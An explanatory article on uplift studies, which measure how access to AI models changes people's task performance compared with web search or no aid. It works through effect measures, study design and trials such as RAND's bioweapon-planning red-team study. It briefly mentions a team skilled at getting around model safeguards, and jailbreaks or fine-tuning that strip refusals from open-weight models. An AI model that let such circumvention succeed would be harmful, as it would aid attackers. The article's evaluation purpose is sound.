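# Measuring how much AI assistance helps people beyond web search and beyond no aid

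## What an uplift study compares, and why a model's test score is not enough

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative such as ordinary web search. Most of these studies concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Some researchers test whether a model makes doctors, programmers or students better at their work. Others test whether it would help an attacker, for example by giving a novice biological knowledge that once required an expert. Both groups use a method taken from medicine and the social sciences, where randomised trials are a standard way to find out what a treatment does.

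Suppose a person with no medical training has to answer 100 multiple-choice questions about official public-health guidance. They could rely on memory (the unaided baseline), use a search engine but no AI tools (the search baseline), or use the search engine and a chatbot together. If the scores are 55, 88 and 91 respectively, the person does 36 points better with both tools than from memory, but only 3 points better than with search alone. Subtraction is only the simplest way to state such a difference, but it shows that how much the model helps depends on the baseline.

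The 55 and the 91 are invented, but the 88 comes from *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tested how well language models know UK government health guidance. People who were not public-health specialists answered 600 of its questions using search engines but no AI, at a suggested pace of two minutes or less per question, and got 88% right. The researchers estimated the highest attainable score at about 97%, so even a perfect assistant could have raised these people's score by only about 9 points.

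### The model's own score

Developers usually measure a model-alone score by giving the model the questions directly, with no human participant. In the health example, a model might score 95 on its own, but we could not infer the 88 or the 91 from that score. The 91 also depends on the person using the model, who may ask a poor question or reject a good answer.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared the accuracy of people alone, two models alone, and people chatting with one of the models on 396 questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. When a model had to reply with a single letter, as is usual in testing, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model reply freely reduced the difference to 10 points. The stronger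 model, GPT-4o, scored 25 points higher than Llama-3.1-8b when each worked alone, but less than 10 points higher when people used them.

The more relevant figure for an uplift study is the correlation between a model's solo accuracy on a question and how much people improved on that question when they had the model. It was about 0.26, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

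Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. In 36% of them, the chatbot gave the correct answer but the person submitted something else. In the other 64%, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had left out part of the problem or asked a slightly different question. A separate copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these percentages depend on the accuracy of its classifications. People using a model sometimes did better than the model alone. With Llama-3.1-8b, accuracy was higher with a person involved on 44% of questions and lower on 39%.

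Trained professionals can also fail to benefit from a strong model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half had their usual reference sources, such as Google and the clinical reference service UpToDate, and the other half had those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, with an estimated difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, scored 92%. Anyone who had seen only that score would have predicted a large gain for the physicians. It is still unclear why they did not get one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible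 explanations, but notes that the trial tested none of them.

People can gain a lot from a model even when it scores higher alone than they do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had internet access with novices who could also use several leading models of 2025. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), yet the models alone often scored higher still. The model also outscored the physicians using it, but they gained almost nothing from it. Only the comparison with people who lacked the model distinguishes the two cases.

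### Potential outcomes and random assignment

The ideal study would compare a person's score using search with the score the same person would have got at the same moment using both search and a model. Statisticians call these scores potential outcomes. Each person has one for every condition, but researchers can observe only one of them, because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once.

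An invented example with four people shows what this does to a study.

| Person | Score with search | Score with search and model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| B | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| C | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| D | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | +10 |

The researcher sees only one score from each row, so they can't fill in the last column for anyone. They can still estimate the average gain of 10 by comparing the right groups. Suppose people choose for themselves, and the two strongest, C and D, use the model. They average 75, while A and B average 45 with search, so the model appears to add 30 points. If A and B use the model instead, they average 65 while C and D average 75 with search, so the model appears to lower scores by 10 points.

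Random assignment removes this bias. There are six ways to give the model to two of the four people, and a fair lottery makes all six equally likely. The differences they produce are −10, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 30, which average exactly 10, the true effect. A single study with four people can still be far off, but the errors average to zero across the possible assignments, and larger groups make them smaller.

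The people who work without the model are the control group. Their average score estimates what the other group would have scored without the model. Researchers call each group an arm of the trial. Goh and colleagues had two arms of 25 doctors, each with 13 senior physicians and 12 residents, so a difference in career stage could not be mistaken for an effect of GPT-4.

This reasoning assumes that "with the model" means the same thing for everyone who has it, and that one person's assignment does not affect another's score. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports, from interviews with 16 researchers who have experience of uplift studies, that both assumptions are hard to meet. Companies update their models during a study, sometimes without notice, and participants in the same class or office share what they have learned.

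### Between-person and within-person designs

In a between-person design, each participant works under only one condition, as in the physician trial. In a within-person design, each participant works under both conditions, usually on different tasks, and the researcher compares each person's results across the two. Differences in ability between participants then largely cancel out, so a smaller group can suffice.

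Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Ten people without a scientific background completed many written tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, typically did one long task under one condition. Alternating made sense for the first group because, if the ten had been split into fixed groups, two or three unusually able people in the same group could have hidden any effect of the models. The weakness of alternating is that someone who learns a useful approach from a chatbot still knows it on the next task, when the chatbot is off limits.

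Chang and colleagues suspected that the study design might change how people behave, so they assigned some participants to answer each question alone before using the chatbot and sent others straight to it. The answer-first version shows how each person's answers changed. With the chatbot, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones, but some of those corrections might have come just from a second look at the question. The straight-to-chatbot version avoids that problem and is probably closer to ordinary use, but it has to compare different people with each other. The gap between the two models was 5 points in the first version and 9 in the second.

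### Construct, internal and external validity

A well-randomised study can still fail to support the conclusion people draw from it. Methodologists sort these failures by the kind of validity they undermine, and three kinds come up often in uplift research.

Construct validity is the match between what a study measures and what the claim is about. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper containing the key method. They acknowledge that the task therefore measured how well people interpret a paper more than how well they find one. A model-alone score has the same problem when someone cites it as evidence of what people can do with the model.

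Internal validity concerns whether access to the model caused the difference between the arms. Contamination, in which members of the control group secretly use a chatbot, makes the two arms more alike and can hide a real effect.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. The effect on students may differ from the effect on lawyers.

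These aims compete. Paskov and colleagues observe that a study lasting weeks in a real workplace looks more like real use but gives participants more chances to share tips or break the rules, while a short session in a supervised room limits those chances but looks less like real use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds another kind of validity, statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data are strong enough to support the number the researchers report.

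### RAND's 2024 study and the trials that followed

RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, published one of the early public uplift studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The study used a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of an adversary, to test whether the language models of summer 2023 would help malicious groups plan a biological attack.

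The main comparison involved 12 teams of three, with three teams working on each of four scenarios. For each scenario, Mouton and colleagues randomly assigned one team only the internet, one the internet and a model labelled LLM A, and one the internet and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with a limit of 80 hours per person, and did no laboratory work. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

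Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, or the square root of their product. This penalises a plan that is weak on one of the two. One team scored 1.25 on biology and 4.50 on operations, which gives 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.88.

Plans from the eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, against 3.52 for the four teams with only the internet. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. LLM A was associated with a gain of 0.12 and LLM B with a loss of 0.56, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored in the range that the report labels satisfactory.

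Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what these models could assist with, but 12 plans are too few to establish that. The four internet-only plans alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread six times the size of the measured effect, though some of it reflects how hard each scenario was. They also say that the make-up of the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. The results of three extra teams, which all had a model but were outside the main comparison, are consistent with this. Two teams whose members knew little about biology or language models produced the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15. The third was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards and scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its score to careful reading of the academic literature, and its plan went through a lighter review than the others.

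The finding also applies only to the models available at the time. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that newer models do raise the danger. It relies on historical cases rather than a trial, so it disputes the conclusion without providing a new measurement.

Randomised trials in laboratories and workplaces followed in 2025 and 2026, including one in which novices did practical laboratory work for eight weeks. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies in their interviews, some still under way in mid-2025. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and all but one were randomised trials.

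"Uplift" is an awkward name for this work because not all of it has found a benefit. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer and cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which access to AI did not improve software developers' performance. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. It also criticises organisations for using "uplift" inconsistently: the UK AI Safety Institute has applied it to help for bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. The term is still in use, so an uplift estimate can be negative, as RAND's was.

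## Defining and calculating differential uplift

"Differential uplift" has no settled definition. People who use the phrase can mean either of two quantities.

"Differential uplift" can refer to two quantities. One is the gain from giving people a model on top of a stated baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense when it defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools, including web search, already allow. The other is a gap between two gains, such as how much more a model helps novices than experts. "Difference in uplift" is a clearer name for that gap, which leaves "differential uplift" for the gain over a baseline. The baseline is web search unless stated otherwise.

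Let N be the average result of people with no aid, S with search only, M with the model only, and B with both.

- Total uplift = B − N
- Differential uplift = B − S
- Difference in uplift = (B − S for novices) − (B − S for experts)

The last formula works equally well for two tasks or two models in place of novices and experts.

Readers need to know the population, treatment, comparison and outcome behind an uplift figure, as well as the formula. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to define all four before they collect data. Together they specify the "estimand", the statistical term for the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. A complete estimand might be "the change in the percentage of first-year biology students who finish this task within eight hours when they have search and model X, compared with search alone". Companies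 are often less precise. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's framework sets its limits at "material uplift" without specifying how large a gain is material.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 novices to three groups of 100 and give each person a task. Ten people succeed unaided, 25 with web search, and 40 with both web search and an AI model.

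Total uplift is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Search accounts for 15 of them and the model adds the other 15, so differential uplift is half of total uplift. A developer who compared the model only with unaided people would report twice the gain it brings to someone who already has a search engine. A 15-point gain means about one extra success for every seven people given the model.

Subtracting one success rate from the other gives the risk difference (in medicine, "risk" means the probability of any outcome, good or bad). Dividing them gives the risk ratio, which is 40/25 = 1.6 for search with the model compared with search alone. The odds ratio divides the odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds are 25/75, or one third, with search alone and 40/60, or two thirds, with search and the model, so the odds ratio is 2.0.

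| Comparison | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over unaided | 15 points | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Search and model over search | 15 points | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Search and model over unaided | 30 points | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The differences for the two steps add up to the total difference (15 + 15 = 30), while the ratios multiply to give the total ratio (2.5 × 1.6 = 4.0 and 3.0 × 2.0 = 6.0). The model contributes as much as search when measured by differences, but less when measured by either ratio, because its step starts from a higher base.

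Authors often say "uplift" without specifying whether they mean a ratio or a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as the main measure, which is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" similarly, as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the baseline probability. If a model raises the success rate from 25% to 40%, both definitions give an uplift of 1.6, while someone else might report the same change as 15 percentage points.

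Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with the model by that of people without it or the model alone, whichever is higher. If the model in the example completed the task in 50% of attempts on its own, the synergy ratio would be 40/50 = 0.8. People would then perform better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone.

#### How precise the 15 points are

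Another 200 people would probably not produce exactly 25 and 40 successes. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from one such sample to the next. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ in arms of n₁ and n₂ people, it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With the numbers above, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100) = 0.065, or about 6.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 to 28 points. The result is therefore consistent with the model hardly helping or roughly doubling the success rate.

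Statisticians usually analyse ratios on a logarithmic scale (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*) and then convert the result back. This gives an interval of 1.06 to 2.4 for the risk ratio and 1.09 to 3.7 for the odds ratio. All three intervals come from the same 200 people and only just exclude no effect, so "doubles the odds" is no firmer a result than "adds 15 points, give or take 13", even though it sounds firmer.

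### Adding an arm with the model but no search

Now suppose a fourth arm of 100 people has the model but no search engine, and 35 of them succeed. The model by itself adds 25 points to the unaided rate, and search by itself adds 15. If the two gains simply added up, people with both aids would succeed 10 + 25 + 15 = 50% of the time. Only 40% of them do. The shortfall is the interaction between search and the model:

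Interaction = B − M − S + N = 40 − 35 − 25 + 10 = −10 points

The negative sign means that the two aids partly replace each other, presumably because they supply some of the same information. The model adds 25 points for people without search but only 15 for people who have it, and search adds 15 points without the model but only 5 with it. The interaction could also be positive, for example if people use search to catch the model's mistakes.

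Medical statisticians make the same comparison when a trial or survey studies two treatments or two risk factors. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* describes the relative excess risk due to interaction, which compares the observed effect of a combination with the sum of the separate effects. In risk ratios, the example gives 4.0 − 3.5 − 2.5 + 1 = −1.0, which is the same 10-point shortfall divided by the unaided rate of 10%.

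Some of the shortfall would appear even if the aids worked independently. Search cuts failures from 90 to 75 (17%), and the model cuts them from 90 to 65 (28%). If each aid prevented the same share of failures whether or not people had the other one, the two together would leave 54 failures and 46 successes. So about 4 of the 10 missing points arise because some people would have succeeded with either aid, and adding the two gains counts them twice. The other 6 suggest that search and the model help with the same difficulties.

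The interaction is also much less certain than the model's 15 points because it combines the sampling error of four arms. Its standard error is 8.6 points, and its 95% interval runs from −27 to 7, so it could be negative or positive. *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing an interaction requires about four times the sample needed to test a main effect.

With an interaction this size, how the 30 points of total uplift divide between the two aids depends on which is counted first. If search is first, each aid gets 15 points. If the model is first, it gets 25 and search gets 5. Averaging the two orders gives the model 20 and search 10. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling* uses Shapley values to divide uplift among the tactics that make up a cyberattack. Someone deciding whether to release a model doesn't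 need the average, because search engines already exist and the release would add 15 points for people who can use them.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

#### Ratios have a ceiling

No success rate can exceed 100%, so a risk ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline rate. If 25% of people succeed with search and everyone succeeds with the model, the ratio is 4. The limit is 100 at a baseline of 1%, 2 at 50%, and 1.25 at 80%.

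Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it has no units, which they say allows comparisons between tasks that use different measures. That argument is weakened by the ratio's ceiling, which falls as the success rate with search rises. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, but no model could reach 5 on a task that more than 20% of people complete with search. A model that raised success from 25% to 95% would score 3.8, while one that raised it from 1% to 6% would score 6.

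The confidence interval for a risk ratio can also extend past the ratio's upper limit. If 5 of 10 people succeed with search and 9 of 10 with the model, the risk ratio is 1.8 and the usual interval runs from 0.94 to 3.5. At a baseline of 50%, the ratio cannot exceed 2, so the top of that interval is possible only if the true search success rate is well below the observed one. *The upper limits of risk ratios and recommendations for reporting risk ratios* recommends checking both the ratio and its interval against the limit.

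#### Ratios are unstable near zero

When almost nobody succeeds at baseline, one person's result can change the ratio a lot. If 1 of 100 people succeeds with search and 4 of 100 succeed with the model, the ratio is 4. One more success in the search group cuts the ratio to 2 but reduces the difference only from 3 percentage points to 2.

The ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds at baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model lets people do something they previously could not, and say it calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true baseline is known to be zero, but a study can observe zero successes by chance. If nobody in a search arm of 100 succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If three people succeed in a model arm of the same size, the ratio is infinite, but even if the model had no effect, three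 successes would all fall in the same arm about a quarter of the time.

A large ratio can also describe a small absolute change, so *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to be wary of studies that report only relative measures.

#### Odds ratios are easy to misread

An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the matching risk ratio, unless both equal 1. The two are close when success is rare, but when success is common, reading an odds ratio of 2.0 as "twice as likely to succeed" can greatly overstate the effect. In the worked example, people are only 1.6 times as likely to succeed.

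*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a drug that raises survival from 70% to 85%. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. The paper also describes a real trial of drug ampoule labels, in which 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one label and 3 of 14 with the other. The odds ratio was 13.4 and the risk ratio was 3.7. Of 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome published in five leading medical journals in 2008, 24 reported an odds ratio for that outcome, all without a warning against treating it as a risk ratio.

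Readers of uplift studies can also mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of accuracies. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. The underlying accuracies, about 5% and just over 17%, differ by a factor of about 3.5.

The conference abstract *Why the relative risk should not be used in meta-analysis* defends odds ratios. It argues that this kind of misreading is trivial compared with the risk ratio's lack of portability, meaning that a ratio found at one baseline may not apply at another. Applying the worked example's result to tasks with other search baselines shows the problem.

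| Success with search | Predicted if the model adds 15 points | Predicted if it multiplies success by 1.6 | Predicted if it doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| 25% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 65% | 80% | 67% |
| 80% | 95% | 128% | 89% |

The risk ratio predicts an impossible 128% in the last row, and the risk difference would also predict more than 100% for any baseline above 85%. The odds ratio always predicts a rate between 0% and 100%, but the prediction can still be wrong because a model may not double the odds on every task. At a baseline of 2%, the predictions range from 3% to 17%, and only a study of such a task could show which is closest.

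The difference is the safest choice for describing a single study. In its training material, Cochrane (2022), an organisation that reviews medical evidence, calls the risk difference the easiest measure to understand and warns that a risk ratio can represent a very big or a very small change. If researchers publish the number of successes and participants in every arm, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

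### Comparing uplift between groups, tasks and models

Suppose the researchers repeat the two search arms with 200 experts, and that 60 of 100 succeed with search alone, compared with 80 of 100 with search and the model.

| Measure | Novices (25% to 40%) | Experts (60% to 80%) | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 15 points | 20 points | Experts |
| Risk ratio for success | 1.6 | 1.33 | Novices |
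| Risk ratio for failure | 0.80 | 0.50 | Experts |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 2.67 | Experts |

The difference in uplift is 15 − 20 = −5 points, so by this measure the model helps novices less than experts. The risk ratio for success, however, is higher for novices. Experts again benefit more when failures are compared, because the model halves their failures but removes only a fifth of the novices'. All of these figures are correct, so anyone who reports that "novices gain more" needs to name the measure. The total number of extra successes in each group is the gain in points multiplied by the number of people in the group. If 10,000 novices and 100 experts attempted the task, the model would produce 1,500 more successes among the novices and 20 more among the experts.

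The same disagreement occurs in real data. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) describes a British trial of whether ultrasound scans affected how many infants with suspected hip problems received treatment. Between infants with different levels of clinical suspicion, the risk ratios were similar (p = 0.14), but the odds ratios and risk differences differed strongly (p < 0.001). White and Elbourne explain that tests on different measures test different hypotheses. The results disagree most when the groups start from very different rates, as novices and experts usually do.

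Which task shows the larger uplift can also depend on whether uplift is calculated as a difference or a ratio. On a virology test, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. On a test about human pathogens, they averaged 10.4% and 41.3%. The gain in percentage points was larger on the pathogen test (31 against 23), but the ratio was larger on the virology test (5.4 against 4.0).

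Comparing two models is simpler if both share a search arm. Each model's uplift over search is B − S, where B is the model arm's score and S is the search arm's score. Subtracting one model's uplift from the other's cancels S and leaves the difference between the two model arms. In RAND's 2024 study, for example, the two models differed by 0.68 on the scoring scale, regardless of what the internet-only teams scored.

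*Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* recommends testing the difference in uplift between groups directly, by comparing it with its own standard error. A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare the verdicts. Suppose that only 70 experts had succeeded with the model, a gain of 10 points. The interval for experts would run from −3 to 23, which includes zero, while the interval for novices runs from 2 to 28, which does not. But the difference in uplift would be 5 points, with an interval from −13 to 23, so the results would give no evidence that the model helps novices more than experts. Because tests of the difference rarely have enough participants, researchers sometimes accept a p-value below 0.10 instead of 0.05, and the tutorial says they should agree on this in advance.

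### Time, quality and uneven gains

Success or failure is often too coarse a measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for several well-defined measurements at key points of a laboratory procedure, rather than a single test of whether uplift occurred. Watching each step can also show researchers why people fail. In that study, the AI gave volunteers false details about the laboratory's equipment, which confused them.

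#### Time saved

If the average time for a task falls from 8 hours to 6, the 2-hour saving can be reported as 25% less time per task or 33% more tasks per hour. A claim that people were "a third faster" should therefore include the hours.

Completion times are harder to compare when some people never finish. Suppose the worked example has an eight-hour limit and the 25 people who succeed with search take 4 hours on average. In the model arm, 25 similar people take 3 hours, and 15 others, who would have failed with search alone, take 7. The average among those who succeed is then 4.5 hours with the model, compared with 4 hours with search, so the model appears to slow people down even though it helped 25 people finish sooner and 15 more succeed.

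One remedy is to assign the full eight hours to everyone who does not finish. The averages are then 7.0 hours with search and 6.6 with the model, a saving of 24 minutes, although this figure depends on the time limit. Medical researchers often use a hazard ratio instead, which compares the rates at which people in each arm reach an outcome over time. Knol and colleagues caution that hazard ratios are also difficult to interpret.

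#### Quality scores

For graded work, the simplest measure is the difference between average scores. If essays average 60 out of 100 with search and 66 with the model, the gain is 6 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between people. With a standard deviation of 12, the standardised gain is 0.5. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 6, the same 6-point gain would standardise to 1.0. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore calls for reporting the gain in its original units as well as in standardised form.

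Vaccaro and colleagues say that their ratio also works for quality scores on a subjective scale, but this is true only if zero means no quality at all. On a scale from 1 to 9, like RAND's, a rise from 2 to 4 is a ratio of 2. If the graders had numbered the same nine grades from 0 to 8, the same rise would be from 1 to 3, a ratio of 3, although the difference would still be 2 grades.

#### Gains that an average hides

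An average gain of 5 points could mean that all 100 people improved by 5 points, or that 90 people gained nothing and 10 people gained 50. The difference may hardly matter to an employer buying a writing tool, but someone worried about misuse might care only about the 10 people. An average near zero can also result from large gains for some people and large losses for others.

Researchers cannot list the individual gains, but the spread of scores is some evidence of how evenly they are distributed. If everyone gains 5 points, the standard deviation stays at 12. If ten people chosen at random gain 50 points each, it rises to about 19, and the top of the range moves much more than the middle. An unchanged spread is weaker evidence of equal gains, since a model that mostly helps the weakest people can also leave the spread unchanged.

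*Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* explains why the extra people who pass a high mark are not necessarily those who benefited most. If the pass mark is 70 and everyone gains 5 points, people who would have scored between 65 and 70 now pass, although they gained no more than anyone else. The review therefore recommends reading such counts alongside the full scores.

The same uncertainty applies to the 15-point difference in the worked example. Random assignment establishes the net effect, but not how many people the model helped and how many it hurt. In every 100 people, the model may have helped 15 who would have failed with search and harmed nobody. Or it may have helped 40 and caused failure in all 25 who would have succeeded with search. Any combination between these extremes with a net gain of 15 also fits the observed success rates. Some harm is plausible,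 since the chatbot led some people in the ChatBench study to abandon right answers.

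## Choosing the baseline: no aid, web search or an earlier AI model

Researchers have to decide what to compare the model with before they can calculate uplift. A hospital choosing diagnostic software needs a different comparison from a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

| Comparison group | What the difference shows | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| People with no aid | What the model does for someone who has nothing else | A charity that wants to put an offline model in clinics without internet access |
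| People with web search | What the model adds to what almost everyone has | A developer worried that a new model could help attackers |
| Human experts | Whether novices with the model reach professional level | A regulator who relies on a task being too hard for amateurs |
| People with an earlier or open-weight model | What one more release adds | A company deciding whether to upgrade |

An arm with no aid rarely matches anyone's real situation, because most people who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine. But it helps in interpreting the other arms. If people with search do no better than people with no aid, the task probably doesn't depend on looking things up, and a model may fail to help for the same reason. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Liao and colleagues had three groups write essays with an LLM, a search engine or no tool. Without the search group, the study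 could not have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of having any outside source.

Web search is the usual baseline in safety work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition in which uplift studies measure a model's effect "relative to status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". However, the status quo differs between people and changes over time.

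An expert baseline shows how far novices are from expert performance. In the earlier worked example, the model raised novices' success rate from 25% to 40%, while experts with search succeeded 60% of the time. The model therefore closed 15 of the 35 points, or 43% of the gap. But experts with the model succeeded 80% of the time, which left novices with the model 40 points behind. Anyone who reports that novices "approached expert level" should therefore say which tools the experts had. Researchers also can't randomly assign expertise, so in comparisons like this one, which Zhang and colleagues also made in their biology study, experts may differ from novices in age, pay and motivation as well.

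McCaslin and colleagues note that developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Under their reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should describe who the human participants were, how they recruited them and how the human test differed from the model's. Those without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

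Paskov and colleagues use "control" for the comparison group inside a study and "baseline" for any reference point that puts the result in context. A published expert score can be a baseline without being a control, since the experts may have done the task in a different year under different rules.

### Marginal risk

The debate over open-weight models made the choice of baseline a policy question. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Critics of open release pointed out that such models could help people do harm, and defenders replied that much of this help was already available elsewhere.

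Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including LLMs. The policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* invited practitioners to consider the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or existing technologies, according to a summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) followed that recommendation and defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search.

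The paper sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Specify the threat, including who might misuse the model and how.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Provide evidence of the additional risk from releasing the weights.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that additional risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

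An uplift study mainly contributes to the fourth step, and its search arm gives some information about the second. It cannot replace the steps about defences. Suppose a model raises the share of people who complete a harmful plan from 25% to 40%, but existing defences stop nine out of ten completed plans in both groups. The share who succeed in causing harm then rises from 2.5% to 4%, a difference of 1.5 points instead of 15. The difference could also be more than 15 points if the model helped people get past the defences.

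*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several of them. It judged the marginal risk low in some cases, including the use of models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. It was assessing the models of early 2024, and expected marginal risk to change as models and defences developed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

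The definition allows two baselines, closed models and existing technologies, which can give very different answers. Suppose an open model and a closed model have the same test scores, and each adds 15 points over web search. The open model then adds nothing over the closed one. But if the closed model refuses most dangerous requests, it may add only 3 points in practice, while someone who downloads the open model can retrain it to stop refusing. The open release would then add 12 points over the closed model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* raises a similar concern about DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China. It argues that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards), and that later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further. A fair comparison therefore uses each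 model in the form that an attacker could get.

### Clinicians with no aid, search and a model

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) measured physicians' performance without aid, with search and with a model. Twenty internal-medicine physicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case they wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms.

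The researchers put the physicians in ten pairs with similar experience and gave each pair about 30 cases. Both physicians in a pair first listed up to ten diagnoses from memory. They then revised their lists, one with search engines and other medical resources and the other with the same resources plus AMIE, an LLM that Google had tuned for diagnosis. The researchers randomly chose which physician got AMIE for each case.

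| Condition | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the top ten | Correct diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, no aid | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Physicians, search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Physicians, search and AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

On the top-ten measure, physicians did 18 points better with AMIE than with no aid, but only 7 points better than with search. On the stricter measure, AMIE added less than 1 point to search, so its advantage over search was mostly in helping physicians include the right answer somewhere on the list. This may be partly because physicians wrote longer lists with AMIE (a mean of 7.6 diagnoses, compared with 6.9 with search and 6.4 unaided), and a longer list is more likely to contain the answer.

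Only the comparison between search and AMIE was randomized. The unaided attempt always came first, so the 18 points include the effect of everything that changed between the two attempts. By the second attempt, the physicians had spent about seven more minutes on the case and had a chance to correct oversights, so some might have improved without any tool. The order could also have made the tools look less useful. McDuff and colleagues report that physicians tended to stick to their initial ideas, and suggest that the two-stage design may have made this worse.

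An additional arm could separate these effects by having physicians revise their lists without any tool. If their accuracy rose from 34% to 38%, for example, about 4 of the 18 points would come from having a second try. The comparison between search and AMIE doesn't need this correction, because both groups had a second try. But that comparison applies only to physicians who have already written down an answer, and someone who consults a model from the start may use it differently.

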